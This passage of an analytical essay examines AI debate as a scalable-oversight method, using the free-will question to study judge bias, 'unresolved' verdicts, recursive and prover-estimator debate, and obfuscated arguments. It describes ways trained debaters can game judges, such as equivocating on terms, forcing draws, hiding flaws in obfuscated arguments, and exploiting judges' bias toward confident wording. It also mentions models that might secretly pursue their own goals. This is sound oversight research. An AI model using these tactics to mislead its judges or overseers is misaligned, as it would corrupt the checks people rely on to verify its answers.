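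In their follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A debate judge usually votes straight after the last argument, so training rewards the immediate effect, most of which may not last. A developer could ask some judges again a few months later, though this would be too slow for routine training. A lasting change of mind would not prove that the new view was right, but a verdict that the judges no longer agreed with would be a poor basis for an answer.

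### Telling chance from bias

Randomness does little harm if the user can see it. A developer who assigns the sides, runs the debate twenty times and gets ten verdicts for each answer learns that the process does not favour either one. Repeating a biased debate is more misleading than running it once, because twenty identical verdicts look like strong evidence even though they may all have the same irrelevant cause, such as speaking order.

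To find such a cause, the developer has to change one feature of the debate and leave the rest alone.

| What decides the verdict | Result of repeating the same debate | Change that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A random tie-break | Verdicts split about evenly | None needed |
| The last word, with a fixed order | The last speaker's side keeps winning | Reverse the order |
| The judge's taste for length or style | The side that suits it keeps winning | Match the length and rewrite the style |
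| The debaters' trained beliefs | The side they believe keeps winning | Use debaters with other beliefs |
| The judge's prior | The side the judge already favours keeps winning | Use judges with other priors |

*When Order Matters* (2026) points out that when models respond to one another, changing the speaking order changes what they go on to say. A developer who reverses the order is therefore comparing two different debates, so a single reversal proves little and both versions need many repetitions. Order also affects some judges more than others. When Rahman and colleagues used models to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, speaking order influenced the small model Qwen-2.5-7B less than it influenced GPT-4o, so results from one judge may not apply to another.

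Large biases are also much easier to find than small ones. Suppose "compatible" wins 67 percent of debates when its advocate speaks last and 38 percent when its advocate speaks first. About 22 debates in each order are enough for this gap to reach two standard errors. Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of speaking last, but "compatible" still wins 52.5 percent of the time. Telling that apart from an even split with the same confidence would take about 1,500 debates. The developer may stop after the first test, satisfied that the order is now fair. But self-play runs for many more rounds, and the remaining 2.5 points are enough to make "compatible" every debater's best answer.

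Once that has happened, repeating the question no longer helps, because the opening answer will be the same each time. The developer must return to debates with assigned sides to see how close the verdicts were. Even then, the last two tests in the table require models or people who really differ. If every available model learned its view of free will from much the same books and websites, replacing one with another could leave the verdict unchanged for that reason alone.

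## Whether "unresolved" can be the winning answer

A debater who may answer only "compatible" or "incompatible" cannot tell the user that the judge was nearly undecided. The rules could fix this by also allowing "unresolved", but trained debaters will give that answer only if it wins.

### What a stalemate report claims

A debater who answers "unresolved" needs to say what would make that answer true. One workable version is that no available argument should move a fair judge past a stated threshold, such as a probability of 0.75 for either side (1.1 in log-odds). For a judge who starts at 0.5, this means the net evidence for "compatible" lies between −1.1 and +1.1 after both sides have made their best replies. The opponent can refute this with a single argument that still moves the judge past 0.75 after the replies. The defender has the same task as van Inwagen's Theist, who only has to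 give the agnostics a reason to doubt each argument.

The threshold has to be explicit, because it alone can determine whether a neutral judge reaches a verdict. A debater who never names a threshold can raise it whenever the opponent makes a strong argument.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes similar evasions in physics debates that OpenAI ran in 2019. One debater argued that water would spill from a tub when air escaped from a floating iceberg, and let "the iceberg" include the air in one step but not in another. In response, the researchers let debaters cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent that had not seen the later arguments. An opponent of "unresolved" could use this method to ask for the threshold before presenting any argument.

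A draw, unlike a stalemate report, is a verdict with no winner. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), a model scores a challenge and its rebuttal, and returns "unresolved" if the scores differ by less than a set margin. No debater proposes that verdict, so none has a chance to argue against it.

Some debate rules do not allow a draw. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies judges who announce in advance how likely each debater is to win after any pair of moves. The two probabilities must add up to one, so a judge who cannot decide between the debaters can at most give each an even chance of winning.

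Draws also create a bad incentive. If a loss scores −1 and a draw scores 0, a debater who expects to lose will try to force a draw. Barnes and colleagues list delay and confusion as possible ways to do this. By contrast, a debater who answers "unresolved" chooses that answer before the arguments begin and loses if the opponent refutes it.

Refusing to answer is different again, because a debater who claims nothing gives the opponent nothing to refute. (Some protocols withhold an answer themselves, but that is the designer's decision and not a debater's.)

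"Unresolved" does not mean a probability of one half. Heads has a probability of 0.5 before a fair coin is tossed, but looking at the coin afterward will settle the question. Someone might give compatibilism a probability of 0.65 and still call the question unresolved because they think no available argument justifies going above 0.75. Rewarding debaters for the probabilities they state is a separate proposal.

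### Three judges and three outcomes

Whether "unresolved" wins depends on how it does against each of the other answers. The table gives invented win rates for three judges. The cautious judge dislikes claims that go beyond the evidence, the decisive judge dislikes answers that leave the question open, and the inconsistent judge has no overall ranking of the three answers.

| | Cautious judge | Decisive judge | Inconsistent judge |
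|---|---|---|---|
| "unresolved" beats "compatible" | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| "unresolved" beats "incompatible" | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| "compatible" beats "incompatible" | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Answers at equilibrium | always "unresolved" | "compatible" or "incompatible", never "unresolved" | each answer a third of the time |

A win still scores 1 and a loss −1, so a 60 percent chance of winning gives an expected score of 0.2. With the cautious judge, a debater who answers "unresolved" can expect 0.2 against either confident answer and 0 against the same answer. A debater who gives a confident answer can expect 0 against the other confident answer and −0.2 against "unresolved". "Unresolved" is therefore the best answer whatever the opponent says, and both debaters will give it.

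The decisive judge reverses the signs, so "unresolved" scores −0.2 against either confident answer and neither debater gives it. The two confident answers tie, which makes any mixture of them an equilibrium. A user will always see either "compatible" or "incompatible", even though this judge has no preference between them.

The inconsistent judge produces a game like rock-paper-scissors. A debater who favoured any one answer would lose to an opponent who gave the answer that beats it, so at equilibrium each debater picks each of the three answers equally often. A user who asks once has a one in three chance of seeing "unresolved".

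That frequency is a poor guide to how open the question is. If "compatible" beat "incompatible" only 52 percent of the time, and the inconsistent judge's other win rates stayed the same, the debaters would give "unresolved" only 9 percent of the time at equilibrium and each confident answer 45 percent. In a circular game like this one, each answer's frequency is proportional to the margin between the other two, so "unresolved" becomes rarer as the two confident answers become more evenly matched, even though a closer contest might suggest a more open question.

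A developer could find out which game a real judge creates before training any debaters on it. Distinguishing a 60 percent win rate from an even split at two standard errors takes about 100 debates with assigned sides, so testing all three pairings would take about 300.

### How model judges treat undecided answers

The available experiments don't include this test, but they suggest that many model judges are closer to the decisive judge. Some experiments don't allow "unresolved" as an answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the judge sees two opposing statements and has to vote for one as correct, even if both seem equally well supported.

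Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) did allow neutral answers in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*. They collected questions on which people disagree, such as whether parallel universes exist and whether one patient should undergo a paralysing procedure to save four others from paralysis. Where they had data on people's answers, they left out questions on which more than 70 percent agreed. They then had five language models answer the questions directly, judge short arguments for each side, and debate.

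The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but they usually took a side when they judged or debated, even though the rules allowed a tie. In an early test without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o often chose one of the two answers. Judges also tended to keep their initial view regardless of who was debating. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that gives balanced answers will also reward balance.

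No debater argued for neutrality, so Radharapu and colleagues did not measure how well "unresolved" would do if one had. Many of their questions also concern taste or social custom, where people can disagree without having argued for long.

Hedged wording may further disadvantage "unresolved". In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored job interview answers, giving confident ones an average of 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610. Three methods of reducing this bias narrowed the gap on average, but some models stayed biased or became more so.

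An earlier study, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), tested LLM judges on pairs of responses where it was known which one people considered better. Adding expressions of uncertainty to the worse response made the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct agree with people 17.1 percent more often. The judges also marked down overly certain wording, though less strongly, and GPT-4o was the least affected by either kind of wording. Newer models may be less sensitive.

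A debater can argue with complete confidence that a question is unresolved, so a judge's bias against hedged wording won't necessarily make that answer lose. Self-play would probably teach debaters to do this. "Every argument for compatibilism assumes what incompatibilists deny" sounds more certain than "I am not sure that compatibilism is true", and a judge who rewards certainty may prefer the first statement even if it is false.

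### What the judge's instructions have to achieve

The same arguments can therefore lead to different equilibria with different judges, and a designer can change the kind of judge by rewriting the instructions. Telling the judge to "vote for the side with the better case" favours the confident answers, while "vote against any answer that claims more than the arguments establish" favours "unresolved". Irving and colleagues' instruction to reward "the most useful true thing" leaves the judge to decide how useful it is to learn that a question is open.

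Good instructions should make a truthful answer win at equilibrium. They should also reward better arguments early in training, when both debaters still argue badly. People have to be able to follow the instructions at both stages.

The simplest instruction for a judge is to vote for whatever seems true after the debate. A judge who knows the free-will literature might vote for "unresolved" every time, however well or badly the debaters argued, so the debaters would have no reason to improve. Catching a debater in a lie would not change this judge's vote, because a quotation invented by the advocate of "compatible" is hardly evidence that free will is incompatible with determinism.

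Another possible rule is that the first debater to say something false loses. This punishes invented quotations, but it also rewards saying as little as possible. A debater could answer "unresolved", decline to elaborate, and wait for the opponent to make a mistake.

Competitive debating has a rule that a claim stands unless the opponent answers it. This rule would force the defender of "unresolved" to engage with the arguments. But it would also increase the advantage of speaking last, since any new argument in the final turn would count as decisive.

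Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, and so to accept anything both debaters agreed on. Each debate also narrowed to a specific claim, and whoever won the dispute over that claim won the debate. These rules make sense for physics questions with one right answer. In a debate about free will, both sides might agree that "free will" has a single clear meaning, and the judge would then accept an assumption that may be causing the deadlock.

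A commenter on the writeup by Barnes and colleagues made a similar point about the question "Are viruses alive?" Biologists understand the complications, and the question loses its importance once people stop insisting on a yes or no. The commenter suggested letting debates end this way, but warned that this might produce many uninformative ties. The approach might also fail on questions of value, where someone may have to choose between two actions even if "right" is too vague to determine which one is right.

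The instructions could require a debater who answers "unresolved" to name the premise that keeps the question open and say what would settle it, which would make the answer more informative. In the free-will debate, the premise might be that a free person must be the ultimate source of their actions. The opponent could then show that the premise is false, or that the main arguments don't depend on it. Early in training, the judge could also reward a better explanation of why the question is open, even if it stayed open throughout training.

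The instructions in an early debate experiment left no room for "unresolved", even when a question was arguable. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. One debater defended the answer marked as correct and the other defended a wrong one. The judges picked the marked answer 84 percent of the time.

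Afterwards, the debaters rated how correct the marked answer was. They called it completely ambiguous or arguable 10 percent of the time, and gave it one of the two lowest ratings another 3 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5 percent, assuming each arguable answer had a 50 percent chance of being correct. They added that the limit might be higher, since people can guess which answer a question writer intended even when they think it is wrong.

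The judges had instructions to make this kind of guess. When a question was unclear, the debaters argued about what its writer meant and what mistakes the writer might have made. A judge who followed the same instruction on the free-will question might ask which answer a philosopher would mark as correct, and choose "compatible" because most philosophers accept it.

Michael and colleagues saw that this would not work for a deployed system, because a user's question comes without a marked answer. They suggested that debaters might need to ask about the user's situation and goals before committing to an answer. When a debate ends in stalemate because the arguments are too complex, they hoped judges would report low confidence and at least avoid being confidently wrong. Their judges could state probabilities, but were consistently overconfident when they reported 90 percent or more.

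### False stalemates

"Unresolved" can also win on a question that has a clear answer, even when the judge reasons perfectly, as Kovařík and Carey's exclusive-or example shows. The question is again whether an odd number of features have the value 1, but this judge considers 0 and 1 equally likely for each feature.

Suppose there are three relevant features, all equal to 1, so the true answer is yes, which counts as 1. Each debater may reveal two features. The honest debater answers 1 and reveals two of the relevant ones. The judge's belief stays at one half, because the last feature is equally likely to make the total odd or even. The opponent answers one half and spends both turns on irrelevant features. The honest debater's payoff is

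|0.5 − 0.5| − |0.5 − 1| = −0.5

so the true answer loses. As long as neither debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, one half is the only optimal answer. The error is always one half as well, since the truth is either 0 or 1.

If each debater could make three arguments instead of two, the best answer would change from one half to the truth. The honest debater would reveal all three features and move the judge to 1, for a payoff of 0.5 − 0 = +0.5.

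In the shorter debate, no argument within the limit can move the judge, but that doesn't mean nobody can answer the question. A report of a stalemate should therefore state the debate's length. A developer could also rerun the debate with more rounds to see whether "unresolved" still wins.

This check could miss the problem, because the judge's belief stays at exactly one half until the last relevant feature appears. Reversing the speaking order doesn't reveal the problem either. Most philosophical arguments are probably less extreme and have some effect before they are complete. But a long proof can look equally unpromising to someone who understands each step and can't see where the steps lead.

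Stalemates can also occur when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. In one of the OpenAI debates, Elizabeth Barnes argued both sides of whether two pipes would squirt water equally far. She believed they would if one ignored friction, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The opposing argument used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but could not say where.

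If the rules had allowed "unresolved", it might well have won, since its defender could have pointed to an apparently sound argument on each side. Barnes and colleagues give a more abstract version of the problem, in which the debaters argue over whether any string of 0s and 1s has a certain property. The honest debater knows that such a string exists but not which one it is, so can't show which part of the opponent's argument is false.

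The claim that no decisive argument about free will exists is hard to refute for the same reason, since refuting it may require finding one. The claim that no such argument is available is weaker, and in practice it means that these debaters can't produce one. Two debaters who share a blind spot can agree on "unresolved" and be right that neither of them can settle the question, even though a better debater could.

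A lazy judge can make "unresolved" win on every question. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting game checks the last number in only 49 percent of debates, and otherwise votes for "unresolved" because it seems safe. The correct count then beats "unresolved" only 49 percent of the time, so both debaters will always answer "unresolved", even though the judge could settle the question by testing one number. Once they agree, they stop practising the arguments that could have shown a more careful judge the truth.

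The judge's instructions could cause this if they make any remaining doubt a reason to vote for "unresolved". Poor arguments could also cause it. When Radharapu and colleagues replaced each side's arguments with one-word answers, the judge became extremely neutral, apparently because it had so little to assess.

A developer can test whether a judge accepts "unresolved" too easily by including questions with known answers and counting how often "unresolved" beats the correct one. If this happens often in arithmetic, there is little reason to trust the judge's verdict on free will. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a judge can correctly reject "unresolved" in arithmetic and still accept it too easily in philosophy.

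### Whether expert disagreement shows that a question is open

A debater defending "unresolved" can avoid answering each argument about free will by pointing out that philosophers have studied the same arguments and disagree. Philosophers who work on peer disagreement study whether this is a good reason to suspend judgment. Peer disagreement occurs when people who are equally well informed and reliable reach different conclusions.

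Suppose two people with equally good eyesight watch a horse race from equally good positions, and each is confident that a different horse won. It seems reasonable for both to become unsure until they see a photograph. Elga (2007) defends a general version of this idea, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement*. On this view, a person should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. If one peer gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, both should move to about 0.5. David Christensen is sympathetic to splitting the difference, and Richard Feldman argues that peers who discover such a disagreement should suspend judgment.

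Even if the equal weight view is right, it doesn't always favour "unresolved". Suppose every compatibilist in the 2020 survey gave compatibilism a probability of 0.8 and everyone on the other side gave it 0.2. With a split of about 59 to 30, the average is 0.60. A judge who accepted this figure would answer "unresolved" if a verdict required a probability of at least 0.75, but "compatible" if it only required one above 0.5.

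*Reflection and disagreement* also denies that Elga's view requires people to suspend judgment on almost everything interesting just because intelligent friends disagree about so much. One way to avoid this result is to question whether the other person is a peer. A compatibilist may think that incompatibilists are also wrong about blame, desert and the sources of action, and so consider them less reliable about free will. Incompatibilists can say the same about compatibilists, though, and a judge would need some view of the dispute to decide which of them is right.

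Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, rejects the equal weight view because it ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2, and two peers who have both misread it believe 0.8. Averaging their probabilities would leave both at 0.8, which treats their mistake as reasonable because they share it. If one of them had read the evidence correctly and believed 0.2, the equal weight view would require both to move to 0.5. Kelly thinks a rational response should take account of both the original evidence and the disagreement.

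On this view, a survey of philosophers can be relevant without settling whether to suspend judgment. A debater arguing for "compatible" could reply that incompatibilists have misjudged the arguments, and the judge would have to examine those arguments to assess the reply. The debate would then return to whether a free person must be the ultimate source of their actions.

The equal weight view may also undermine itself. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson 2013) points out that philosophers disagree about the view, so someone who follows it should become less confident in it. The paper argues that the view's advice then becomes incoherent in a wide range of cases. A defender could exempt the view from its own advice, but would have to explain why disagreement matters for free will and not for the equal weight view.

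Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* divides the main positions on disagreement into steadfast views, on which people may keep trusting their own judgment, and conciliatory views, on which they should become less confident. Steadfast views risk dogmatism because they make it easy to decide that an opponent was never a peer. Conciliatory views allow other people's disagreement to overrule what seems true to someone who has studied the arguments carefully.

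The stalemate report does not strictly depend on this dispute, because it is a claim about how the arguments should affect a fair judge. Van Inwagen, who believes free will is incompatible with determinism, could accept "unresolved" as a description of the arguments and still keep his own answer. But a debater who uses expert disagreement as evidence needs the judge to think that disagreement matters, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

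A judge with conciliatory views may accept the survey as strong support for "unresolved", while a steadfast judge may conclude only that some of the respondents are mistaken. If these views shift the win rates enough, the conciliatory judge will behave like the cautious judge in the table, and the steadfast judge like the decisive one. Debaters trained with the conciliatory judge would then learn to say that the free-will question is open, while those trained with the steadfast judge would learn never to say so.

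## Protocols that return no answer when human judgment is too fragile

A debater will answer "unresolved" only if the judge rewards that answer. In another approach, the debaters argue for definite answers, but the protocol gives the user no answer if the result depends on human judgments that could easily be wrong. These protocols are versions of recursive debate, which reduces a large question to small ones.

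### Breaking down the free-will question

In recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims that together support it. The opponent picks a subclaim to challenge, the first debater splits that one too, and they continue until they reach a subclaim the judge can check directly. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, an AI proposes a change to a large program, and a second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single step that relies on a software library, and then to whether the installed version of the library matches its documentation. The judge can check this without understanding the rest of the program.

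Each debate follows one path through the possible arguments. The safety case sketch from UK AISI uses M for the full process, in which debaters write out every argument and counterargument and human judges assess every path. Running M would take far too much work, and debate is meant to reach the same answer with much less. Even a perfect debate protocol is therefore only as accurate as M, which depends on how people answer the small questions.

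Suppose Alice defends "compatible" with two subclaims:

- A person acts freely if she acts on her own reasons and nobody compels her.
- Determinism allows people to act on their own reasons without compulsion.

Bob challenges Alice's first subclaim. He describes a woman whose character a designer planned in every detail before her birth, so that she would one day decide, for her own reasons, to steal from her employer. Nobody compels her, so that subclaim implies that she acts freely. The judge must now make a leaf judgment about whether she is responsible for the theft.

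Incompatibilists typically say no, and add that a character produced by blind causes is no different. Some compatibilists say yes, while others look for a difference between being designed and growing up normally. Alice can split the question again by asking whether the woman would have responded to a good reason not to steal, and whether the cause of her character matters. Both sides can agree on the first question, but they disagree about the second for the same reasons they disagree about free will.

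In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect the same problem when AI systems do safety research. Existing protocols rely on one person being able to judge each small question clearly and correctly, but some small questions will still divide experts. Splitting a question helps when people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often they do.

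Most people probably find it easier to form an opinion about the designed woman than about compatibilism, but that doesn't make the opinion more reliable. A judge committed to compatibilism may call her responsible because the theory requires it, and then the leaf judgment only repeats what the judge already believed.

### Letting the critic overwrite some answers

Adding more judges does not correct a mistake that they all share. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a protocol that tolerates a limited number of such errors:

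1. Assume that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones.
2. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to defeat her argument.
3. Bob chooses a rule that picks out certain questions, covering at most a fraction ε of them.
4. Whenever the debate puts one of those questions to a person, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes.
5. Alice wins only if her argument still succeeds.

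If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win at equilibrium exactly when some argument for her statement would survive errors in any fraction ε of the answers.

This protects against hidden mistakes because, by assumption, there are few enough wrong answers that Bob could correct them all with the changes he is allowed. An argument that survives every change Bob is allowed to make would therefore also succeed if all the answers were correct, so its conclusion is true if its steps are sound.

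Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob may overwrite ten answers. He can defeat an argument that rests on one judgment by overwriting that judgment. If 25 separate judgments support Alice's statement and she needs only a majority of them, she still wins, because Bob can overwrite at most ten and the other fifteen are a majority.

A developer could run this protocol twice on free will. In the first run, Alice defends "compatible" using the judgment that the designed woman is responsible, and Bob overwrites that judgment. In the second, she defends "incompatible" before a judge who thinks the woman is not responsible, and Bob overwrites that judgment too. If her other arguments are equally fragile, she loses both times.

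| Can Alice establish "compatible"? | Can Alice establish "incompatible"? | What the developer can report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | "Compatible" |
| No | Yes | "Incompatible" |
| No | No | No answer, because the result depends on judgments that may be wrong |
| Yes | Yes | A fault in the protocol, because people made too many errors or an argument had a bad step |

Nobody has to defend uncertainty here, so a judge who dislikes hedging cannot vote against it. Bob can also cancel a judge's leaning by overwriting the answers it affects, if there are only a few. But if a compatibilist outlook shapes the judge's answers to hundreds of questions, Bob can't overwrite them all, and the verdict will still depend on who is judging.

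The protocol can also return no answer to questions that have clear answers. A claim about the exact number of primes below a trillion depends on classifying every number correctly, so Bob could defeat a true count by overwriting one answer. In a comment on UK AISI's sketch, Irving points out that ordinary software can answer some of the small questions in place of people. A developer could have a program test whether each number is prime and prevent Bob from overwriting the results, but no program can answer the small questions about the designed woman.

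### Which errors to count

ε is a fraction of some set of questions, so its value means little until the developer chooses that set. Irving considers using either the questions people normally receive or the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge.

On free will, the choice of which questions to count could determine the result. Suppose ε is 0.1 percent, and one in 100,000 everyday questions is about the responsibility of people with strange histories. If the developer counts everyday questions, Bob can overwrite every answer about such people and about 99 equally rare topics, so neither side will establish much about free will. But if the developer counts the questions that end free-will debates, and a fifth of them concern strange histories, Bob can change only 0.5 percent of the answers about strange histories. The protocol might then return a confident verdict, even though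 people's opinions are the same in both cases.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and his writing on AI safety, raised a similar problem in a comment on Irving's post. He imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, Bob can overwrite every answer relevant to it, because those answers are a tiny fraction of all the answers about programs. Alice then loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle. Dai's argument assumes that Bob sees the question before choosing his rule, which he does in the more detailed version of the protocol.

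Another drawback of counting everyday questions is that debaters may learn to bring the judge strange questions that people seldom meet, and most of these could be among the small fraction that people get wrong. A developer can always observe what trained debaters ask, but may not know what people are normally asked. With either set of questions, the claim that people answer all but a fraction ε correctly remains an assumption.

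Dai also asked how to choose ε for questions that have no known answers. Irving replied that a larger, more expert team with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would help to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, he said, a developer could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it a little, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

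Neither method helps much with the question of free will. Experts have debated it for centuries and still disagree. Raising ε until the system stops being useful measures how much caution the developer can accept, not how often people are wrong.

If a question has a correct answer, disagreement among judges sets a minimum for their error rate. When 60 percent call the designed woman responsible and 40 percent don't, at least 40 percent are wrong. Agreement is less informative because everyone may share a mistake. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error rate is too simple because people make more errors when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. Debaters may be able to influence some of those conditions.

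Bob's rule also has to cover every question that might come up, which is far too many for him to list. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject a given question, and he returns to the same saved state each time, so his answers cannot drift. The developer samples questions to check that Cliff does not reject too many.

Cliff would have to work out in advance which judgments will matter in arguments he has not yet seen. Irving considered building up the rule during the debate, but different branches can lead to the same questions, which makes it hard to divide up Bob's allowance. Debaters with limited computing power can also use only rules with short descriptions, such as "Reject judgments about people whose character somebody designed." Bob might miss human mistakes that have nothing in common, because no short rule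 would cover them.

### Prover-estimator debate

Recursive debate also has a weakness that does not depend on human error. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime. She divides its possible factors, up to its square root, into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but finding a factor could take any computer too long. Bob knows that one of the ten subclaims is false but has to guess which one to challenge. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

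Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, states the subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue. She earns a reward only if she can tell whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

In the prime example, Bob can give each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90 percent is too low, nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1. One time in ten, she has picked the false subclaim and loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, so hiding the error no longer gives an advantage.

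A full debate repeats this over several rounds:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for the main claim.
2. Alice says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the main claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses the same amount.
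5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

If Bob lies at the start, he must either keep lying until the human judgment exposes him or switch to the truth and contradict himself. The stakes grow so that an honest Alice gains more when this happens than she lost in earlier rounds.

The protocol works only if Alice's argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims have a limited effect on the main claim. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every δ, the answer to the main claim changes with probability at most ρδ when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ. A small ρ means a robust argument. The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* corrects this definition, after three of its researchers found an error in the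 original main theorem.

Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the main claim is that most studies do. To overturn it, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An argument that needs all its premises is more fragile. Suppose Alice has five true premises, and Bob says that exactly one is false but he can't tell which. He gives each premise a probability of 80 percent, which is only 20 points too low, yet his probability for the conclusion is zero. Here ρ is 5, and with a hundred essential premises it would be 100.

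A large ρ also means that training takes many more debates. The number needed before the rewards become useful grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. For three rounds, that factor is 64 when ρ is 4 and a million when ρ is 100.

Many philosophical arguments are delicate. Alice's first subclaim about free will covers everyone who acts on their own reasons without compulsion, so one convincing exception refutes it. One convincing exception would also refute the incompatibilist principle that responsible people must be the ultimate source of their actions. But Alice needs only one stable argument, and she might find one by replacing a general principle with many ordinary cases.

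If she can't, the protocol rejects her argument even when it is correct, because it cannot distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. UK AISI calls this returning no answer and considers it safe but not useful. Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. Rejecting everything suspicious will always keep out bad arguments, and the hard part is to keep the good ones.

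The protection against wrong answers also holds only on average over many questions. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a developer can tell whether training has worked by checking whether Alice's average payoff is above a known threshold. If it is, she answers almost all questions correctly. But if the training set contained 10,000 questions about software and one about free will, her average could be above the threshold whatever she said about free will. The user would then get a definite answer to the one question where the protocol should have given none.

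Alice could also produce a false answer by shifting the meaning of a word, as the debater did with "the iceberg", and UK AISI warns in its sketch that prover-estimator debate has no check against this. She could use "free" to mean acting on one's own reasons when she argues that determinism allows freedom, and to mean deserving blame when she states her conclusion. People could judge every subclaim correctly without noticing the switch. Cross-examination penalizes such inconsistencies, and UK AISI hopes that a future protocol will combine it with prover-estimator debate.

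UK AISI does not propose using its system on questions like free will. Its sketch excludes value judgments, and whether the designed woman deserves blame would probably count as one.

### Many arguments with one weakness

Alice could try to make her case stable by collecting many pieces of evidence, so that no single one matters much. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. But it is hard to know whether the evidence is independent.

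Bowkis, Irving and colleagues discuss this problem for research that AI systems might one day do on the safety of their successors. In their example, an AI writes ten papers, each giving some reason to think that the next model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory would undermine them all, so together they are less reassuring than ten independent pieces of evidence would be.

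Suppose, for illustration, that each paper doubles the odds that the model is safe. Ten independent papers raise the odds by a factor of 1,024, but ten papers that repeat one piece of evidence raise them only by a factor of 2. Even if every paper were right about its own result, an overall assessment that treated the repeated evidence as independent would badly overstate the odds.

Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of results can be dependent even when no pair is, so comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal the problem. For example, when someone tosses two fair coins, there are three facts to record, which are how the first coin lands, how the second lands, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

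Alice could do the same with free will by presenting 25 cases of people who act on their own reasons and seem responsible. Bob would have to change 13 answers to overturn the majority, so her case looks stable. But if all 25 answers depend on the assumption that the origin of a person's character doesn't matter, an error in that assumption would undermine them all. The protocol would then return "compatible" when it should return no answer.

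Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols do not handle correlated uncertainty well enough. In the July 2026 version of prover-estimator debate, Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to Alice's subclaims, which lets him say that the subclaims are likely to fail together. But the number of combinations doubles with each subclaim, reaching 1,024 for ten and about 34 million for 25. Alice therefore has to present only a few subclaims at a time, and Bob may miss a connection between subclaims in different parts of the debate.

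Irving's overwriting rule handles shared errors more directly. If judgments that assume origins don't matter are rare enough, Bob can reject all of them without estimating how strongly they depend on one another. However, he can reject them just as easily when they are correct.

Guan and Hou had larger models check each final subclaim several times and took a majority vote. This corrects occasional errors, but it doesn't change a judgment about the designed woman that a model makes consistently.

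### Dai and Irving on whether philosophy can wait

Dai has doubts about debate beyond how to choose ε. In his essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he describes philosophy as a method that may be able to solve any problem but is extremely slow. A proof ends a dispute in mathematics, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing mistakes, but there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every question in philosophy.

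He compares philosophy to a machine that prints an answer and can revise it any number of times. The machine has solved a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is correct, but an observer never knows whether the current answer is the last. Ending a debate about free will after a fixed number of rounds is like reading the printout at an arbitrary moment. The result, whether a definite verdict or a refusal to answer, might change if the debate continued.

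Dai also doubts that a model could learn philosophy by imitating people. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to past ideas. A model might learn evaluation from examples of human verdicts. But it would have few examples of people proposing new philosophical ideas, and nobody can directly observe how a philosopher's way of thinking changes. A judge model trained on people's first reactions to the designed woman would not learn how their answers might change after a year of thought.

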